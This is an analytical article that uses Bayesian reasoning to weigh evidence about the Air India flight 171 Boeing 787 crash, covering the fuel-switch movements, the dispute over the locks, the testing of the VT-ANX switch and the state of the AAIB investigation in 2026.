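The crash by itself was weak evidence that the 787 was dangerous. The type had made roughly 5 million flights. At the 737NG's rate of 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures, the chance of at least one fatal hull loss in that many flights is about 33%. If a fault had tripled the rate, exactly one crash would be about 1.35 times as likely as without the fault, which raises a 10% prior probability of a fault only to 13%. To judge whether the 787 had a fault, an observer needed to know what had happened to the aircraft.

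### The record as a prior

Before any details of a crash are known, the manufacturer's record can supply the prior probability that the manufacturer caused it. Suppose that 10% of crashes like this one stem mainly from the manufacturer. This figure is illustrative, though in Boeing's ten-year tables component failure, including poor maintenance, accounts for about one in six fatal accidents.

Of 100 such crashes, the manufacturer would be mainly responsible for 10 and other causes for 90. If a manufacturer with a poor record caused crashes at twice the usual rate, the same amount of flying would produce 20 crashes due to the manufacturer and still 90 due to other causes. Its share would rise to 20 in 110, or about 18%, and the odds that it was mainly responsible for a given crash would double from 1:9 to 2:9.

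A poor record is therefore a reason to look harder at the manufacturer, but even if it doubles the odds that the manufacturer was mainly responsible, there is still an 82% chance that something else was. Evidence about the particular crash can easily matter more than the record.

| Evidence from the crash itself | Probability the maker was mainly responsible, ordinary record | The same, poor record |
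|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely if the maker was responsible | 53% | 69% |
| 3 times as likely if the maker was responsible | 25% | 40% |
| None yet | 10% | 18% |
| Twice as likely if the maker was not responsible | 5% | 10% |
| 10 times as likely if the maker was not responsible | 1% | 2% |

If evidence is twice as likely when the manufacturer was not responsible as when it was, it exactly cancels the effect of the poor record. Stronger evidence that the manufacturer was not responsible outweighs the record.

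### The preliminary report

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), part of the Ministry of Civil Aviation, published a 15-page preliminary report on 12 July 2025. It concerned the two fuel switches on the console between the pilots, one for each engine. Setting a switch to RUN lets fuel reach the engine, and setting it to CUTOFF stops the fuel. Pilots use the switches to start and shut down the engines. To move one, a pilot has to lift it over a stop called a detent, which is meant to prevent accidental movement.

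Seconds after take-off, both fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF within a second of each other. Eastern Eye's *India says no defect found in Air India Boeing 787 fuel switch* (2026) reports that on the cockpit recording one pilot asked the other why he had switched off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. According to The Federal, the switches then returned to RUN, but the engines could not recover in time.

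The AAIB summarised the exchange without publishing a transcript or identifying the speakers. Roy points out in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the AAIB also did not establish why the switches had moved. The exchange shows that one pilot believed the other had cut off the fuel and that the other denied it. It does not, alone, show who was right or whether anyone had touched the switches.

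Even so, the report changed the odds a great deal by making many possible causes unlikely, such as a structural failure or a fault in one engine. Its effect on the probability that Boeing was responsible depends on how often a manufacturer's fault would produce this record compared with other causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 400 crashes caused by a manufacturer would produce this record, as would 1 in 100 crashes with other causes. The record would then be four times as likely if the manufacturer was not responsible, and the probability would fall from 18% to about 5%. Someone who thinks electrical faults could easily produce the record would choose different figures.

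### Why might the switches have moved?

One possibility is that somebody in the cockpit moved the fuel switches, deliberately or by mistake. The AAIB has not said so. It told India's Supreme Court that it had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*). Investigators considering every cause might well do this whatever they suspected, so it is weak evidence of what the AAIB believes.

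The captain's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots object that the preliminary report concentrated on the pilots' actions without conclusive evidence. They have asked the Supreme Court to set up an independent committee under a retired judge. The NGO Safety Matters Foundation has filed a similar petition, and The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026) also mentions one from a law student. Petitioners argue that nobody can trust the investigation without independent access to the cockpit recording. The AAIB replies that Indian law forbids it to give such recordings to an outside committee or the public.

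Investigators have good reason to keep recordings confidential, partly because it encourages crews to speak freely and witnesses to cooperate. But releasing a paraphrase of two sentences a year or more before the full analysis invites people to draw conclusions about the two pilots, who died in the crash and cannot respond.

The New Indian Express's *AI171 crash* (2026) reported that families of the victims were still waiting for an explanation a year after the crash. They need one whether the fault lay with Boeing, Air India or someone else.

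The pilots' federation suspects an electrical fault. Its main evidence concerns the ram air turbine, a small wind-driven emergency generator that extends from the aircraft when normal power sources fail. The Wire reports that the federation gave the Supreme Court a sequence of events in which the turbine came out too early for the switches to have caused the power loss. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that the federation has also asked the AAIB to consider a US firm's findings.

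If the turbine came out before the fuel stopped, some other failure must have come first, which would be strong evidence against the idea that moving the switches started the accident. The Wire says the sequence "starkly refutes" that idea, which is too strong when the dispute is about a few seconds. The turbine would also have come out if the switches had moved first, since both engines were losing power. Settling the order of events requires the detailed flight data, which the AAIB has not published.

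An electrical explanation also has to account for the recorded movement of both switches. The flight recorder logs an electrical signal from each switch, and a wiring or computer fault could in principle change that signal without the switch moving. The fault would have to change both signals within a second and then change both back. Designers keep the controls of the two engines separate so that no single fault can stop both, which makes this explanation less likely. It is still possible, because designers can misjudge how far a fault will spread, as Boeing did with the 787's battery.

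### The locks on the switches

A defective lock could have let the switches move too easily. In 2018 the FAA warned in an information bulletin that the locking feature might be disengaged on certain Boeing models, including the 737 and the 787. The AAIB reported that Air India had not made the suggested inspections, because they were optional. In 2019 and 2023, however, Air India had replaced the module that holds the switches, for unrelated reasons.

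Two days after the preliminary report, India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), ordered airlines to inspect the locks. The order was almost no evidence of a flaw in the aircraft, because a cautious regulator would have ordered the inspections whether or not it suspected one. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, nevertheless thought the order potentially pointed to a flaw.

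ThePrint reported that Air India found no problems with the locks. In August 2025, the Ministry of Civil Aviation told parliament that airlines had complied with the order.

A defective lock alone is not enough to cause the crash, because something still has to move the switch. On flight 171, both switches would have had to move almost at once. If the same faulty part or bad installation affected both locks, one bump could move both switches, so it would be wrong to multiply two small probabilities together and call the result impossible.

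### A report from another 787

On 2 February 2026 Air India grounded another 787, VT-ANX, after it flew from London to Bengaluru as flight AI132 and landed safely. A pilot had written that the left fuel switch slipped from RUN to CUTOFF when pushed slightly and did not lock firmly, according to News On AIR's *DGCA orders OEM-level inspection of Air India Boeing 787 fuel control switches* (2026).

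If the lock was defective, this was a harmless failure that might have had the same mechanism as the earlier crash. But pilots were also more likely to report problems with these switches after the crash, even if the switches were no worse than before.

Air India tested the switch with DGCA officers present, and the manufacturer concluded that it worked as designed. The ministry said that the force needed to unlock the switches was within limits and that a video on social media showed the wrong procedure, according to IANS's *Air India plane's fuel control switches found to be okay*. Air India also reinspected the switches on 33 of its 787s and found no defects.

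Thirty-three clean inspections make a common defect less likely but cannot exclude a rare one. If 1 in 100 aircraft had a bad lock, there would be a 72% chance of finding none in 33. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of aircraft with a bad lock is about 9%. Both figures assume that the inspections would find every bad lock.

In May the DGCA ordered a closer examination at the manufacturer's premises in the United States. An Indian official told Eastern Eye that the regulator wanted to know whether pressure at a particular angle could move a locked switch. That is a better test than repeating the standard check, which might miss a design weakness that every aircraft shares.

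### Which aircraft's switch did Boeing test?

In late July 2026 several outlets reported that the Indian government had found no defect in the fuel switch, but they disagreed about which switch it was. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) and The Wire both said it came from the crashed aircraft.

The parliamentary answer concerned the aircraft in the February incident, not the one that crashed. In a written reply to the upper house on 27 July, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), the junior aviation minister, Murlidhar Mohol, said a detailed examination, including the "structural integrity of Fuel Control Switch detents", had found no abnormality. He said the DGCA had ordered the tests as part of its checks after the February incident. The order, reproduced in Aviation & Defence Universe's *DGCA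 directed OEM to inspect Fuel Control Switch*, names VT-ANX. Bakaya and Sharma (2026), in *Air India Crash Probe*, also reported that the switch belonged to a separate investigation.

The confusion matters because a clean result from the crashed aircraft's own switches would be direct evidence about the cause. A clean result from VT-ANX makes a weakness in the design of the lock less likely, but does not rule out a defect found only on the crashed aircraft. If, for illustration, switches with a shared weakness passed such a test 3 times in 10 and switches with a sound design passed 19 times in 20, the result would cut the odds of a shared weakness to about a third of their previous value.

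The test was also incomplete. NDTV's *AI-171 Probe Enters Final Stage, No Fault Found In Fuel Switch* noted that when Mohol replied, engineers were still examining the whole thrust control module, the unit that contains the switches. Boeing was doing the testing and has an obvious interest in the result. The DGCA had required its own officers to be present, which is some protection.

### Which causes the factory complaints bear on

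The complaints about 787 production are good reasons to suspect some kinds of failure and almost irrelevant to others.

| Possible cause | Relevance of the production complaints |
|---|---|
| The fuselage breaks apart | High: Salehpour's complaint was about how its sections fitted |
| Damaged wiring sends a false signal | Moderate: John Barnett's complaint was about metal near wires |
| A defective lock lets a switch slip | Low: the complaints were not about the switches, and Air India had replaced the module in 2023 |
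| The layout of the controls makes a mistake too easy | Almost none: this would be a design fault, not a production fault |
| Somebody moves the switches, or an airline maintains them badly | Almost none |

The complaint about the fuselage was the most serious for the 787 as a whole, but nothing in the preliminary report suggests that flight 171 broke up before it lost power. The complaint about shavings is relevant to the electrical explanation. If the probability that damaged wiring caused the crash were 2% (an invented figure), evidence that tripled the odds would raise it only to about 6%. The aircraft had also been in service for more than 11 years. Shavings can wear through insulation slowly, so a long delay is possible, but many flights without trouble make a serious manufacturing defect less likely.

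The doubling of the odds in the earlier example is an average over all the ways a manufacturer can cause a crash. Once investigators know that both engines lost their fuel, most of those ways are ruled out, and only the part of Boeing's record that concerns the remaining ones should count. People who cite Boeing's general record often miss this distinction.

### The investigation in late 2026

The AAIB missed the usual one-year target for a final report and instead issued an interim statement on 12 June 2026. The bureau said investigators were analysing the evidence and asked people not to speculate, according to IANS's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026). The Wire reported that veteran investigators thought the statement fell well short of what international rules require.

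In July the AAIB told the Supreme Court that it expected to have a draft final report in October. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, said the Court would receive the draft under seal and that investigators had run four simulation tests a petitioner had requested. The Court allowed the pilots' federation to send its material to the AAIB.

At a hearing on 18 November, Mehta said that the investigation was near its end and asked for another two to three weeks to comply with international procedures. Those procedures give the countries where the aircraft was designed and built a role in the investigation, so the United States is involved. The judges agreed to wait. The AAIB had not published its final report by then, and the cause remained officially undetermined.

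### What a finding would show about Boeing

Whatever the AAIB concludes, its report will not settle whether Boeing has a systemic fault. Suppose such a fault would raise the share of crashes for which the manufacturer is mainly responsible from 10% to 18%, and an observer is 60% sure that Boeing has one. If the AAIB finds that Boeing was mainly responsible for this crash, the observer should become about 73% sure, and if it finds that Boeing was not, the observer should fall only to about 58%.

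The second change is so small because most crashes have other causes even when the manufacturer is a bad one. A finding that somebody moved the switches would have no bearing on the 33 product audits that Boeing failed in 2024, nor would it fix the missing inspection records on the 787.

A finding against Boeing could carry more weight than the example allows, depending on its details. If a lock had failed, the AAIB would need to find out whether Boeing had received reports of similar failures and how it had judged them. If Boeing had treated such reports as minor, as it did with the MD-11's engine mount, that would be evidence about its management. A single badly made switch from a supplier would be weaker evidence, and some of the responsibility would fall on the FAA, which had made the 2018 inspections optional, and on Air India, which had not carried them out.
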